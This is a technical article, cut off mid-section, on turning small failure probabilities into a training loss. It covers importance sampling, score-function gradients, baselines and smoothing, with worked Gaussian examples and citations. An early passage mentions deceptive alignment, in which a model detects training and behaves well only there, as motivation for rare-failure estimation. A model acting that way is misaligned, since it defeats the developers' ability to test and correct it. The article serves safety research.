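# Using the gradient of a small failure probability as a training loss

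## Why a failure probability gives no usable gradient by default

A failure probability is the chance that a system does something it must not do when its inputs or its own choices vary at random. Engineers compute failure probabilities for structures under random loads, and banks compute them for extreme losses. In machine learning, a developer can also try to train a model to lower its failure probability.

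Each training step computes the gradient of a loss, meaning its derivatives with respect to the model's parameters θ, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A failure probability can therefore serve as a loss only if its gradient can be computed. The obvious way to compute it returns zero, and the obvious fix returns mostly noise. Researchers have four main ways around this. They reweight samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, replace the sharp pass/fail test with a smooth one, integrate over the boundary between passing and failing, or propagate a whole distribution of inputs through the network at once.

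Safety researchers want such a loss because ordinary training minimises an average, and a one-in-a-billion event barely changes an average. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant that offers sensible advice on nearly every project but would do enormous harm if it proposed a doomsday device even once. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain why behaviour that never appeared in training matters. A deployed model may handle far more inputs than it trained on, and those inputs may come from a different distribution, possibly one that an attacker chose. A model could also detect signs of a training environment and behave well only there, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which searches for failing inputs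 and trains on them, but it requires finding one. The Center works on estimation in the hope that a gradient of the failure probability could lower the chance of failures that nobody has found.

### Definitions, and an example with known answers

Call one use of the model a run. The failure indicator equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over all the runs that could happen is the failure probability, p(θ). It helps to have a finer number behind the verdict, so let the failure margin g be a number computed from the run that is at most zero exactly when the run is a failure. For a classifier, g could be the network's output for the correct label minus its largest output for any other label. Then

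p(θ) = E[1{g ≤ 0}],

where E means the average over the randomness and 1{…} is the indicator.

Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, add this quantity to an ordinary loss f:

F(θ) = f(θ) + γ p(θ).

The training objective has to keep the ordinary loss f, because driving p almost to zero is usually easy and useless on its own (an assistant that refuses every request never gives dangerous advice). The penalty weight γ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for fewer failures. If the developer instead minimises f subject to p staying below a tolerance of, say, 0.001%, γ is the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint. It has to be of order 1/p for the penalty γp to be comparable to f.

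Now take a model with one parameter and one random input. Its output is Y = θ + X, where X follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a run fails when Y exceeds 4. The margin is g = 4 − θ − X. Write φ(c) for the height of the bell curve at c and Q(c) for the area under it beyond c. At θ = 0,

p = Q(4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵

dp/dθ = φ(4) = 1.34 × 10⁻⁴

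d log p/dθ = φ(4)/Q(4) = 4.23.

About one run in 31,600 fails. With the right answers in hand, any method for estimating the gradient can be checked against them.

By the chain rule, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Since p is a positive number, the two gradients point in the same direction, however many components θ has, but the gradient of log p is longer by a factor of 1/p, which is 31,600 here. The derivative of log p is larger because it measures proportional change, whereas the derivative of p measures absolute change, and p is already too small to fall by much. For example, moving θ from 0 to −0.1 cuts p by about a third, but only from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.07 × 10⁻⁵.

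The gap widens as failures get rarer. At θ = −2 the derivative of p has fallen 22,000-fold, to 6.1 × 10⁻⁹, while the derivative of log p has risen to 6.16. Gradient descent on p alone with an ordinary step size will therefore barely change θ. When the loss also includes f, the sizes of the two gradients also affect the direction of the combined gradient. Using log p instead causes a problem when a sample contains no failures, because the estimate of p is then 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

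### Why the sampled derivative is zero

Suppose a developer draws a thousand values of X, keeps them fixed, and plots the fraction of runs that fail as θ varies. The plot is a staircase that jumps by 1/1000 each time θ passes a value that pushes one more run over the threshold, and is flat between jumps. Training software computes the slope only at the current θ, which is almost surely on a flat part, so it returns 0. More samples make the steps smaller and more numerous, but the slope between them is still 0.

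The true curve p(θ) is smooth and does rise. To see where the slope went, move θ up by a small amount δ. A run changes from passing to failing only if X lay in a strip of width δ just below the threshold, and the chance of that is about δφ(4). When it happens, the indicator changes by a full 1, so the rate of change for that run is 1/δ. The average rate is 1/δ times δφ(4), which is φ(4), the right answer. As δ shrinks, the average stays put, but it rests on ever fewer runs with ever larger values. In the limit every run but a vanishing few contributes 0, and the average of the derivatives is

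E[d/dθ 1{θ + X > 4}] = 0, while d/dθ E[1{θ + X > 4}] = 1.34 × 10⁻⁴.

Using a small but finite δ doesn't rescue matters, since the variance of the rate grows like φ(4)/δ.

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes the same problem for classifier accuracy. The boundaries between labels move continuously with θ, so a small enough change in θ doesn't change the label of a given input unless that input is exactly on a boundary. In Wu's phrase, the expectation and the gradient "don't commute". The standard workaround is to train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, which varies smoothly. This usually produces accurate classifiers, but when a network is too small to do both perfectly, the parameters with the lowest cross-entropy are not in general those with the highest accuracy.

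A gradient of zero is easy to recognize as wrong, but a function with both a slope and a jump can give a wrong gradient that looks reasonable. *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the function equal θ when U is at most θ and 0 otherwise. Its average is θ², with derivative 2θ. The derivative of the sampled function is 1 when U is below θ and 0 when U is above it, which averages to θ. The missing half of the gradient comes from the jump at U = θ, which moves as θ changes.

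Sornwanee wrote this to correct a 2025 method by Geng and colleagues for training a neural network on integer programs. Their argument for swapping gradient and average required only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere. The staircase meets that condition, but the swap fails because the staircase is not continuous. In a one-variable example, Sornwanee found that the faulty gradient still always pushes towards the feasible solution, which may explain the method's good results. With two variables, this is no longer guaranteed. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a gradient is correct.

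### The two places θ can enter

What a developer can do about the jump depends on where the parameters sit.

In the distribution case, θ shapes the distribution of what gets sampled, and the failure test stays fixed. A language model that draws its reply at random is like this, and so is a policy, the rule by which a reinforcement-learning agent picks its actions. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, call such parameters distributional. Write π(y; θ) for the density (or, for text, the probability) of an output y. The indicator doesn't contain θ, so the derivative passes it by and lands on π, which is smooth:

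∇p = ∫ 1{y fails} ∇π(y; θ) dy = E[1{y fails} ∇ log π(y; θ)].

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π. The factor ∇ log π is called the score, and it is the derivative of a sample's log density with respect to the parameters of its distribution. In the running example, Y is normal with mean θ, so the score is Y − θ, which equals Y at θ = 0. The average of Y over runs, counting passes as 0, is exactly φ(4).

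This route requires the developer to know only whether each output failed and how its log probability depends on θ. It needs no derivative of the failure test, so the test can be a black box and the outputs can be discrete. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies it to text, with a training term that lowers the log probability of sequences drawn from a second distribution that favours bad outputs. The same structure occurs in engineering when a designer controls the average of a random input but not the physics, as in *Risk-averse design optimization with CVaR constraints via multifidelity tail-region correction* (2026).

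Mohamed and colleagues also describe a measure-valued gradient, which is estimated by expressing the derivative of the density as a difference of two densities and sampling from both. This takes two evaluations per parameter, which is too many for a large network.

In the boundary case the inputs come from a fixed distribution and θ changes what the model does with them. An image classifier facing a fixed stream of pictures belongs here. So does the set-up of *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025), where a response depends on random inputs of fixed density and on one deterministic parameter, and failure means crossing a threshold. The density of the inputs doesn't contain θ, so the score is zero and the formula above has nothing to work with. The derivative has to go through the indicator. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability*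 (2025) carries this out with the Dirac delta δ(·), an infinitely narrow spike of area 1. With failure at g ≤ 0, the result reads

dp/dθ = −E[δ(g) ∂g/∂θ].

Only runs with a margin of exactly zero contribute, so the average becomes an integral over the surface where g = 0. In the running example, ∂g/∂θ is −1 and the average of δ(g) is the density of g at zero, which is again φ(4). But a random run lands on that surface with probability zero, so some approximation has to use the region around it. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (2018), for instance, estimates the density of the margin at zero from nearby samples. Smoothing the indicator, integrating over the boundary and propagating a distribution through the network all suit this case, but they need more than a pass/fail result, either a differentiable margin or access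 to the network's internals.

The running example fits both descriptions. Either θ shifts the distribution of Y past a fixed threshold, or X has a fixed distribution and θ moves the threshold to 4 − θ. Mohamed and colleagues call the second form a sampling path, and it exists for many continuous distributions. Differentiating along the path tends to give low variance, but they point out that it doesn't work for discontinuous functions, such as an indicator. Rewriting a distribution problem as a boundary problem therefore replaces a smooth density with a jump. A language model's choice of words has no smooth path to differentiate along.

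A language model can also be an example of the boundary case. Wu and Hilton study models that always output the single most likely next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). These models are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. There are only finitely many prompts of a fixed length, so p(θ) is itself a step function with a vast number of tiny steps, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Any useful gradient in this setting is the slope of a smooth curve drawn through the steps.

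### How many runs plain sampling needs

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the true value and the estimate's average over many repetitions. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from that average. The derivative of a sampled indicator is 0 every time, so it has no variance, but its bias is the entire true gradient. The score formula has a variance problem but no bias, which matters because, as Mohamed and colleagues note, the standard convergence guarantees for noisy gradient descent rely on unbiased gradients.

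For a small quantity the natural yardstick is relative error, the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the quantity estimated. An estimate of 0 for a probability of 10⁻⁶ is off by only a millionth in absolute terms and is worthless all the same. The relative error of plain sampling takes a few lines to derive. One indicator has average p. It takes only the values 0 and 1, so its square equals itself and also averages p, and its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

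relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about a hundred failures, however rare they are. In the running example that means 3.2 million runs for one estimate, and training needs a fresh estimate at every step. To guarantee a given accuracy, Lam and Meesena use Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance that the estimate is off by more than a fraction ε of p is at most (relative error)²/ε². Guaranteeing an error within 10% at 95% confidence this way takes about 63 million runs.

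With far fewer runs, the estimate is usually 0. Ten thousand runs of the example contain no failures 73% of the time, and Wu and Hilton point out that a sample mean of 0 cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. To get reference values for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they ran small models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Even with that many inputs, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times, which gives a relative error near 50%.

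The score gradient is no better, although it is correct on average. In the running example, the relative error of a one-run estimate is 178, to three figures, for both p and dp/dθ. With batches of a thousand runs, the computed gradient is exactly 0 in about 97% of batches. In the rest it is at least thirty times too large, because each failing run contributes more than 4/1000 and the true value is 0.000134.

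### Drawing from a distribution that fails more often

Importance sampling attacks the variance by drawing from a different distribution, the proposal q, under which failures are common, and then correcting the count. Each sample carries an importance weight, its original density divided by its density under the proposal (statisticians also call this the likelihood ratio). The correction is exact because multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

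p = ∫ 1{x fails} π(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} [π(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over samples from q. It is unbiased if q has nonzero density wherever failures can occur.

In the running example, if we draw X from a normal distribution with mean 4 instead of 0, half of the runs fail. A sample x has weight exp(8 − 4x), so a run that fails at x = 4 counts as 0.000335 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as 0.000006. The average over all runs is still 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, but the relative error of one run falls from 178 to 2.1. An estimate with 10% relative error therefore takes about 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

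Importance sampling's advantage over plain sampling grows as the failure becomes rarer. With the threshold raised to 6 and the proposal centred there, the relative error per run is about 32,000 for plain sampling and 2.6 for importance sampling. An estimator is efficient if its relative error grows more slowly than exponentially as the failure becomes exponentially rarer. Unlike plain sampling, importance sampling with the shifted normal meets this definition.

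The perfect proposal is the original distribution restricted to the failing runs and rescaled to total 1. Every weight then equals p, so a single sample gives the exact answer, but the rescaling requires knowing p. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes importance sampling algorithms as attempts to approximate this ideal, and notes that they have to find many failures to learn from.

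A proposal that misses some of the failures can make the estimate badly wrong. If the model in the example also failed when Y fell below −4, p would double, but the proposal centred at 4 would produce a sample in that second region only about six times in 10¹⁶ draws. The estimate would still be unbiased in theory, but in practice it would settle at half the true value, and the error would be undetectable from the samples.

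Reweighting alone doesn't restore the gradient either. In the boundary case, the weights depend only on the inputs, so the reweighted indicator is still a step function of θ, and its derivative is zero except at the jumps. In the distribution case, however, the developer can multiply each weighted failure by its score to get an unbiased estimate of ∇p from the runs that fail.

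## Score-function gradients from importance samples

Importance weights and scores together give an unbiased gradient of the exact failure probability, and both are easy to compute for language models. A model has to generate a reply one token at a time, but Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a single pass through the network then gives the probability of every token in the finished reply. Weights and scores therefore take little compute once a reply exists. Finding failures takes most of the compute, and the failures used to estimate p can also be used to estimate its gradient.

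### Deriving the gradient

Start from the importance-sampled form of p, with the dependence on θ written out:

p(θ) = E_q[1{y fails} π(y; θ)/q(y)],

where E_q means the average over samples from the proposal q. The samples, the failure test and q itself don't contain θ. It appears only in the numerator of the weight, which is smooth, so the derivative can move inside the average:

∇p = E_q[1{y fails} (π(y; θ)/q(y)) ∇ log π(y; θ)].

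Only failing samples contribute to the gradient estimate, each by its weight times its score. This estimate is valid if q is positive wherever failures can occur and the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on θ.

If q is the model's distribution at the current θ, every weight is 1 and the estimator reduces to the plain score formula. Nakayama (1995) derives this formula in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators in Simulations* by fixing a reference value θ₀, sampling from the model at θ₀, and differentiating the weight π(y; θ)/π(y; θ₀) at θ = θ₀.

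The denominator has to stay constant during differentiation, even if the developer moves the proposal between training steps. Suppose the proposal in the running example is a normal distribution centred 4 above θ, so that it follows the model. If the software keeps the samples fixed but differentiates the whole weight, including the denominator, the derivative of the log weight is (y − θ) − (y − θ − 4) = 4, when it should be y − θ. The estimate then averages 4p = 1.27 × 10⁻⁴, which is only 5% below the right answer, so the mistake is easy to miss. If the software also lets the samples move with θ, the weights no longer depend on θ. θ then affects the estimate only through the jump of the indicator, which the software doesn't differentiate, so the computed derivative is 0. The usual safeguard is a stop-gradient operation, which makes the software treat the proposal's density as a constant.

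### The average score over failures

Dividing the gradient by p gives a useful identity:

∇ log p = ∇p/p = E[∇ log π(y; θ) | y fails].

The gradient of log p is the average score of the failing outputs. In the running example the score is the output itself, so the value 4.23 for d log p/dθ is the average output among runs that exceed 4. Gradient descent on log p therefore lowers the log probability of each failure in proportion to how often it occurs, which is likelihood training on a data set of failures with the sign reversed. The language-model method lowers the log probability of sequences from a second distribution that favours bad outputs. It follows this gradient to the extent that the second distribution matches the true distribution of failures.

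The failing outputs in the example also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 around the mean of 4.23, so a single draw from the failure distribution would give the gradient of log p with a relative error of 5%. Nearly all the computation goes into getting such draws. In practice a developer has weighted samples, and can estimate the gradient by dividing the weighted sum of scores by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias.

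The identity also limits how large the gradient can be. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive a bound that holds for every event of a given probability. They get there through Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Write s for the score and let a be any positive number. Then

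p exp(a E[s | y fails]) ≤ E[1{y fails} exp(a s)] ≤ E[exp(a s)].

The first inequality holds because the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because dropping the indicator can only add positive terms. Taking logarithms and dividing by a,

d log p/dθ ≤ (log E[exp(a s)] + log(1/p))/a.

Choosing a to minimize the right-hand side gives the tightest bound. In the running example the score is standard normal, so log E[exp(a s)] = a²/2 and the minimum is √(2 log(1/p)) = 4.55, compared with a true value of 4.23. (The paper prints 2M + 1 under the root, with M = log(1/p), but its general formula gives 2M.) The better-known Cramér–Rao inequality, which uses only the variances of the indicator and the score, gives a bound of 178. Dupuis and colleagues call that kind of bound "rather useless" for rare events, because it grows like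 1/√p as p shrinks, while the true sensitivity barely grows.

Since the bound requires no failing samples, a developer can use it to rule out parameters that hardly matter or to catch a broken estimator. In the example, an estimate of 10 for d log p/dθ would have to be wrong. The bound also explains why the derivative of log p rose only from 4.23 to 6.16 when θ moved from 0 to −2, although p fell about 32,000-fold. For an event that rare, the derivative cannot exceed 6.44, whatever the shape of the failure region.

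### What the gradient costs in the running example

With plain sampling at θ = 0, a run contributes y if y exceeds 4 and 0 otherwise. The average contribution is φ(4), and the mean square is

E[1{Y > 4} Y²] = 4φ(4) + Q(4) = 5.67 × 10⁻⁴.

Dividing the second moment by φ(4)² = 1.79 × 10⁻⁸ gives 31,657, and subtracting 1 gives the variance of one run relative to the squared gradient. Dividing that variance by 0.1² gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10%, about 3.2 million, the same as for estimating p.

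Now draw y from a normal distribution with mean 4, which gives each sample the weight exp(8 − 4y). A failure at y = 4 contributes 0.000335 × 4 = 0.00134 to the gradient, and one at y = 5 contributes 0.00003. To find the mean square, square the weight and the score. One of the two factors of the weight converts the average over q back into an average over the original distribution, which leaves

∫₄^∞ y² exp(8 − 4y) φ(y) dy = e¹⁶ ∫₈^∞ (z − 4)² φ(z) dz = 17 e¹⁶ Q(8) = 9.40 × 10⁻⁸.

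The first equality follows from completing the square in the exponent and substituting z = y + 4. Dividing the result by φ(4)² gives 5.25, so the relative variance of one run is 4.25 and a 10% relative error takes about 425 runs, slightly fewer than the roughly 450 needed for p itself. Among failures, the weight falls and the score grows as y rises, so their product varies less than the weight alone.

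The same calculation works for any threshold c with the proposal centred at c. The relative variance is 2π(1 + c²) exp(2c²) Q(2c) − 1, which is close to 1.25c − 1 for large c, so it grows linearly with the threshold while p shrinks faster than exponentially. At a threshold of 6, importance sampling needs about 670 runs and plain sampling about 100 billion. At a threshold of 10, where p is 8 × 10⁻²⁴, importance sampling needs about 1,160.

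### Why a good sampler for p is good for its gradient

The example is unusually simple, and a proposal that suits p could in principle be bad for the gradient. Researchers have sometimes reused such a proposal for the gradient without a guarantee that it performs well. In *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019), the gradient is a ratio of two averages. The paper's performance guarantees for importance sampling cover only the denominator, but its numerical studies use the same proposal for the numerator.

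Bai, He and colleagues (2022) prove in *Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Gradient Estimation* that this is safe under three conditions. The random input X must be Gaussian. A run must fail when a piecewise linear function of X exceeds a threshold, so that the failure region splits into a finite number n of flat-sided pieces, each with positive probability. Whatever the developer averages over the failures must be a piecewise polynomial in X. Score-function gradients for the mean of a Gaussian meet this last condition because the score is linear in X.

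*Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) describes a standard way to construct the proposal distribution for any fixed decision θ. The developer first finds the dominating points, which are the most likely ways to fail within each part of the failure region. The proposal is a mixture with one component centred on each point. In the Gaussian case, the components are Gaussians with the original covariance and equal weights.

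By the theorem, the mean square of a one-sample estimate, divided by p², does not grow exponentially as the threshold rises. The one-dimensional example shows why. Every failing y is at least c, so its weight exp(c²/2 − cy) is at most exp(−c²/2), and the squared weight is at most exp(−c²). Since p² is about exp(−c²)/(2πc²), the exponentials cancel in the ratio, leaving powers of c. Multiplying by a score linear in y adds a few more powers of c but no exponential. With several pieces, Bai and colleagues bound the weight on each piece in the same way, with an extra factor n.

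Bai and colleagues divide by p² rather than by the squared gradient because a gradient can vanish when positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the model in the running example also failed below −4. At θ = 0, a small upward shift would add as many failures at the top as it removed at the bottom. The derivative would be 0, so no noisy estimate of it could have a finite relative error, but the same estimate could have a very small error relative to p. When p is known, the error in ∇p divided by p is the error in ∇ log p, which makes this a sensible measure for training on log p. It is less useful to a developer who needs the direction of a gradient that is small compared with p, and Bai and colleagues concede that its usefulness depends on what the gradient is for.

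In their test of the score function, X has two independent Gaussian coordinates with means θ and 0. A run fails when either 2X₁ + X₂ or X₁ + 2X₂ exceeds the threshold. They estimated the average of X₁² + X₂² + 0.01, counting non-failing runs as 0, and its derivative with respect to θ at θ = 0. As the threshold rises from 4 to 11, the failure probability falls from about 6% to just under one in a million. The table shows the variance of a single run divided by the square of the average.

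| Threshold | Average, importance sampling | Average, plain | Derivative, importance sampling | Derivative, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 18.2 | 5.12 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 51.3 | 8.90 | 242 |
| 7 | 2.85 | 754 | 18.6 | 4,980 |
| 9 | 4.68 | 15,700 | 44.3 | 169,000 |
| 11 | 6.29 | 1,290,000 | 79.0 | 19,200,000 |

For the derivative, the figure grows 15-fold with importance sampling and about 235,000-fold without. The derivative looks harder to estimate than the average mostly because its columns are also divided by the square of the average. At threshold 7, the average is 0.0189 and the derivative is 0.0425. Dividing by the square of the derivative instead reduces the figure from 18.6 to about 3.7, so a 10% relative error requires roughly 370 runs.

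The sampler also worked on a financial option whose payoff grows exponentially with X, not polynomially as the theorem assumes. As the strike price (the level the assets must reach for the option to pay out) rose from 58 to 70, the figure for the derivative rose from 0.55 to 18 with importance sampling and from 4.7 to 16 billion without it.

Many neural networks produce piecewise linear failure regions. A rectified linear unit outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so a network built from such units is a piecewise linear function of its input. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) develops the underlying sampler for such networks and finds the dominating points by solving a sequence of optimisation problems that include binary variables. The guarantee for gradients still falls far short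 of what training a large network would require. The number of pieces, which enters the bound as the factor n, can be enormous. More importantly, the parameters in the score-function result describe the distribution of the inputs, whereas training changes the network's weights.

### Rare failures that matter to only one parameter

Nakayama earlier proved a similar result for machines whose components rarely fail and are quickly repaired. The failure rates shrink with a small number ε, while the repair rates stay constant. The rare event is the whole machine failing before it returns to the state in which every component works. The parameters are the failure rates, which belong to the sampling distribution, so the score formula applies.

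In one of Nakayama's examples, a machine has two pairs of components that fail at rate ε and a single component that fails at rate ε³. The machine breaks down when both components in a pair have failed or when the single component has. At ε = 10⁻⁴, Nakayama's formulas imply that plain simulation needs about 1 million cycles to estimate p with a relative error of 10%. The same accuracy takes 5 million cycles for the derivative with respect to one pair's failure rate, and 40 billion for the derivative with respect to the single component's rate. The single component causes only about one breakdown in 40,000, so the estimate of p hardly changes if the simulation includes none of those breakdowns. But when a component fails, the score for its failure rate is roughly 1 divided by that rate. The single component's score is therefore very large in the few breakdowns it causes, and they contribute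 most of the derivative with respect to its rate.

An importance sampling scheme called balanced failure biasing removes the problem. In states where both failures and repairs are possible, it gives failures a fixed share of the transitions and makes all possible failures equally likely. With a share of one half, the three estimates take about 1,700, 4,400 and 200 cycles, however small ε is. Nakayama proves that under this scheme the relative error of every such derivative stays bounded as ε goes to 0.

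The paper also reports a simulation of a computer system with processors, disk controllers and 24 disks. The exact sensitivity of the mean time to failure to the failure rate of one cluster of disks was −277. From a million simulated events, plain simulation estimated it as −712, with a 99% confidence interval of ±570%, while balanced failure biasing gave −274, with an interval of ±35%. *Likelihood Ratio Sensitivity Analysis for Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Glynn, 1994) reports similar results from earlier experiments, in which gradient estimates for such models were not significantly noisier than estimates of performance. However, *On Derivative Estimation of the Mean Time to Failure in Simulations* (1998) shows that plain simulation can estimate an average easily but its derivatives badly.

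A neural network could have the same trouble with a parameter that matters only for an uncommon kind of failure. A proposal that concentrates on the most common failures may estimate p very well but give a useless derivative for that parameter. Even the perfect proposal for p, the exact distribution of failures, would rarely sample the single component in Nakayama's machine. With many parameters, no one proposal is ideal for every partial derivative. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) handles this in reinforcement learning by favouring actions whose contribution aligns with the expected direction of the whole gradient.

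### When the proposal misses something

A proposal that misses a failure region distorts the gradient more than the estimate of p. If the model also fails below −4 and the proposal is centred only at 4, the estimate of p is half its true value, which might be tolerable. But the estimated derivative converges to 1.34 × 10⁻⁴, while the true derivative is 0. Following that estimate and moving θ to −0.1 would lower the estimated failure probability by a third but raise the true one by 9%, because failures below −4 would increase more than failures above 4 decreased.

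The width of the proposal matters as well as its position. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that importance weights can have infinite variance even between two Gaussians. The variance is finite only if the proposal's variance is more than half that of the original distribution. In the running example, a proposal centred at 4 with variance 0.4 would still produce failures half the time. But its density falls off so quickly that a rare sample far above 4 would carry a huge weight, and the variance of the estimate would be infinite. A modest batch would probably contain no such sample and so would not reveal the problem.

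One protection is to mix the proposal with a small share ε of the original distribution, which prevents any weight from exceeding 1/ε. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture to keep every scenario possible when evaluating a walking robot. The robot fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 attempts, so plain testing would take around 280,000 attempts to see 100 failures. Mixing limits the effect of large weights, but hidden failures can still go unsampled. If a tenth of the samples came from the original distribution, the failures below −4 would still turn up only about three times per million samples.

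All of this is harder in high dimensions. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) says that accuracy depends on the density of the failing runs divided by the proposal's density, so the proposal has to match the failures in every coordinate, including those that don't affect failure. If a Gaussian proposal's mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 1,000 irrelevant coordinates, the mean square of the weights is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as large as it would be without those offsets.

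Text has this problem because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the model gives every token in a 1,000-token reply a probability 1% higher than the proposal does, the reply's weight is about 21,000. Han and Hu warn that in long agentic traces, where a model works through many steps, these weights can span several orders of magnitude, so a few replies dominate the average. Using each token's own weight avoids the product, but it gives the gradient of a surrogate objective, not of p.

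*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found, in an illustrative experiment with Gaussian policies, that importance sampling made the high variance of score-function gradients much worse. This result may not carry over to rare failures, where the developer chooses a proposal specifically to produce the samples that plain sampling lacks. Reinforcement learning typically uses importance weights to correct for samples from a slightly different policy, which was not chosen to reduce variance.

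### What baselines can and cannot do

The standard way to reduce the variance of a score-function gradient is to subtract a baseline b from the outcome before multiplying by the score. The average score over all outputs is 0, so subtracting b leaves the gradient unbiased as long as b doesn't depend on the sample whose score it multiplies. Han and Hu show that this also holds with importance weights. A popular choice for b is the average outcome of a group of samples, which depends slightly on each sample, but the only effect is to shrink the gradient by a known factor.

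Baselines are very effective at removing an uninformative constant from the reward. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. Maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising failures, but nearly every run now contributes its full score, which is pure noise. In the running example, reaching a 10% relative error would take 5.6 billion runs. Subtracting a baseline of 1 changes the reward to 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure, which reduces the number of runs needed to 3.2 million.

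After that, even the best constant baseline gains almost nothing. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this baseline, which is the average outcome with each sample weighted by its squared score. For the failure indicator in the example, it is 0.000567 and saves about 1,800 of the 3.2 million runs. The remaining variance comes from whether a batch happens to contain a failure, which a constant baseline can't change.

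Decugis and colleagues also split the gradient in a way that shows how little the passing runs contribute. Their setting is the mirror image of this one, because the rare event there is a correct solution to a hard problem and training tries to make it more common. Applied to failures, the formula is

∇p = p(1 − p) (average score over failures − average score over passes).

In the example, the average score is 4.23 over failures and −0.00013 over passes. Passing runs typically have scores of magnitude 1, positive or negative, so detecting such a small average takes a huge number of runs. If every run in a group passes and the baseline is the group's average, each outcome minus the baseline is exactly 0, and so is the gradient estimate. One of the compared methods multiplies by 1/p to get the gradient of log p, but the estimate for such a group is still 0.

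Baselines have also helped with long runs. The score of a long run is a sum over its steps, so its variance grows with the run's length, which gave the method a poor reputation in simulation. *Efficient estimators for likelihood ratio sensitivity indices of complex stochastic dynamics* (Arampatzis, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet, 2015) shows that subtracting the mean removes this growth for quantities averaged over time. However, the variance formula still contains the mean square of the observed quantity, which is p for an indicator. Dividing the variance by the squared gradient, which is roughly proportional to p², gives the usual factor of 1/p.

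A baseline can be harmful when the proposal is aimed at failures. In the running example with the proposal centred at 4, subtracting b = p raises the theoretical variance about 2 million-fold, because passing samples, which have the largest weights, now contribute to the estimate. Most of this variance comes from samples near −4, which the proposal almost never produces. Any realistic batch lacks these samples, so the baseline term doesn't average to 0, and with a thousand samples the resulting error is typically several percent of the gradient. The best constant baseline for this proposal is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the developer should leave the baseline out.

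### Parameters that only move the boundary

These estimators don't directly help when θ changes what the model does with inputs from a fixed distribution, because every score is then 0, whatever the importance weights. Bai and colleagues treat one case in which the density doesn't depend on θ. In that case, θ changes the size of the loss when a failure happens but not which samples fail. Differentiating the loss on each failing sample then gives the right gradient, and the same proposal keeps the variance low. But a failure probability counts every failure as 1 whatever θ is, so the derivative on each failing sample is also 0.

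The running example avoids this problem because the density of its output is known and smooth in θ. The same approach doesn't work for a deep network. Its output distribution also depends on the weights, but computing the density would require adding up the contributions of all the inputs that lead to each output.

The developer could instead add random noise to the model's output. If the example's output were θ + X + 0.1Z, with Z another standard normal variable, then for a given X the output would have a density that depends on θ, and the score would be Z/0.1. The formula works again, but it gives the gradient for the noisier model, whose failure probability is 9% higher. The scores are also less informative, because each one reflects only the small added noise. Plain sampling would need about 19 million runs for a 10% relative error, six times as many as before. Adding less noise would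 bring the failure probability closer to the original, but estimating the gradient would take even more runs.

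## Smoothing the failure indicator

Adding noise to the model's output gives the score formula something to differentiate, but it wastes runs because the developer has to sample the noise as well as the input. The developer can instead average over the noise exactly. For a given input X, the noisy output θ + X + hZ exceeds 4 with probability Φ((θ + X − 4)/h), where Φ(c) = 1 − Q(c) is the area under the bell curve below c. In terms of the margin g = 4 − θ − X, this probability is Φ(−g/h). If the developer averages this probability rather than a sampled 0 or 1, reaching a 10% relative error at h = 0.1 takes about 1.9 million runs instead of 19 million.

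The function Φ(−g/h) falls smoothly from near 1 for clear failures to near 0 for clear passes, and equals ½ at the boundary. The smoothing width h sets how gradual the change is. Royset and Polak (2004), in *Reliability-based optimal design using sample average approximations*, arrive at the same formula by adding a small normal error to the margin of a structure whose failure region is too irregular for their exact method.

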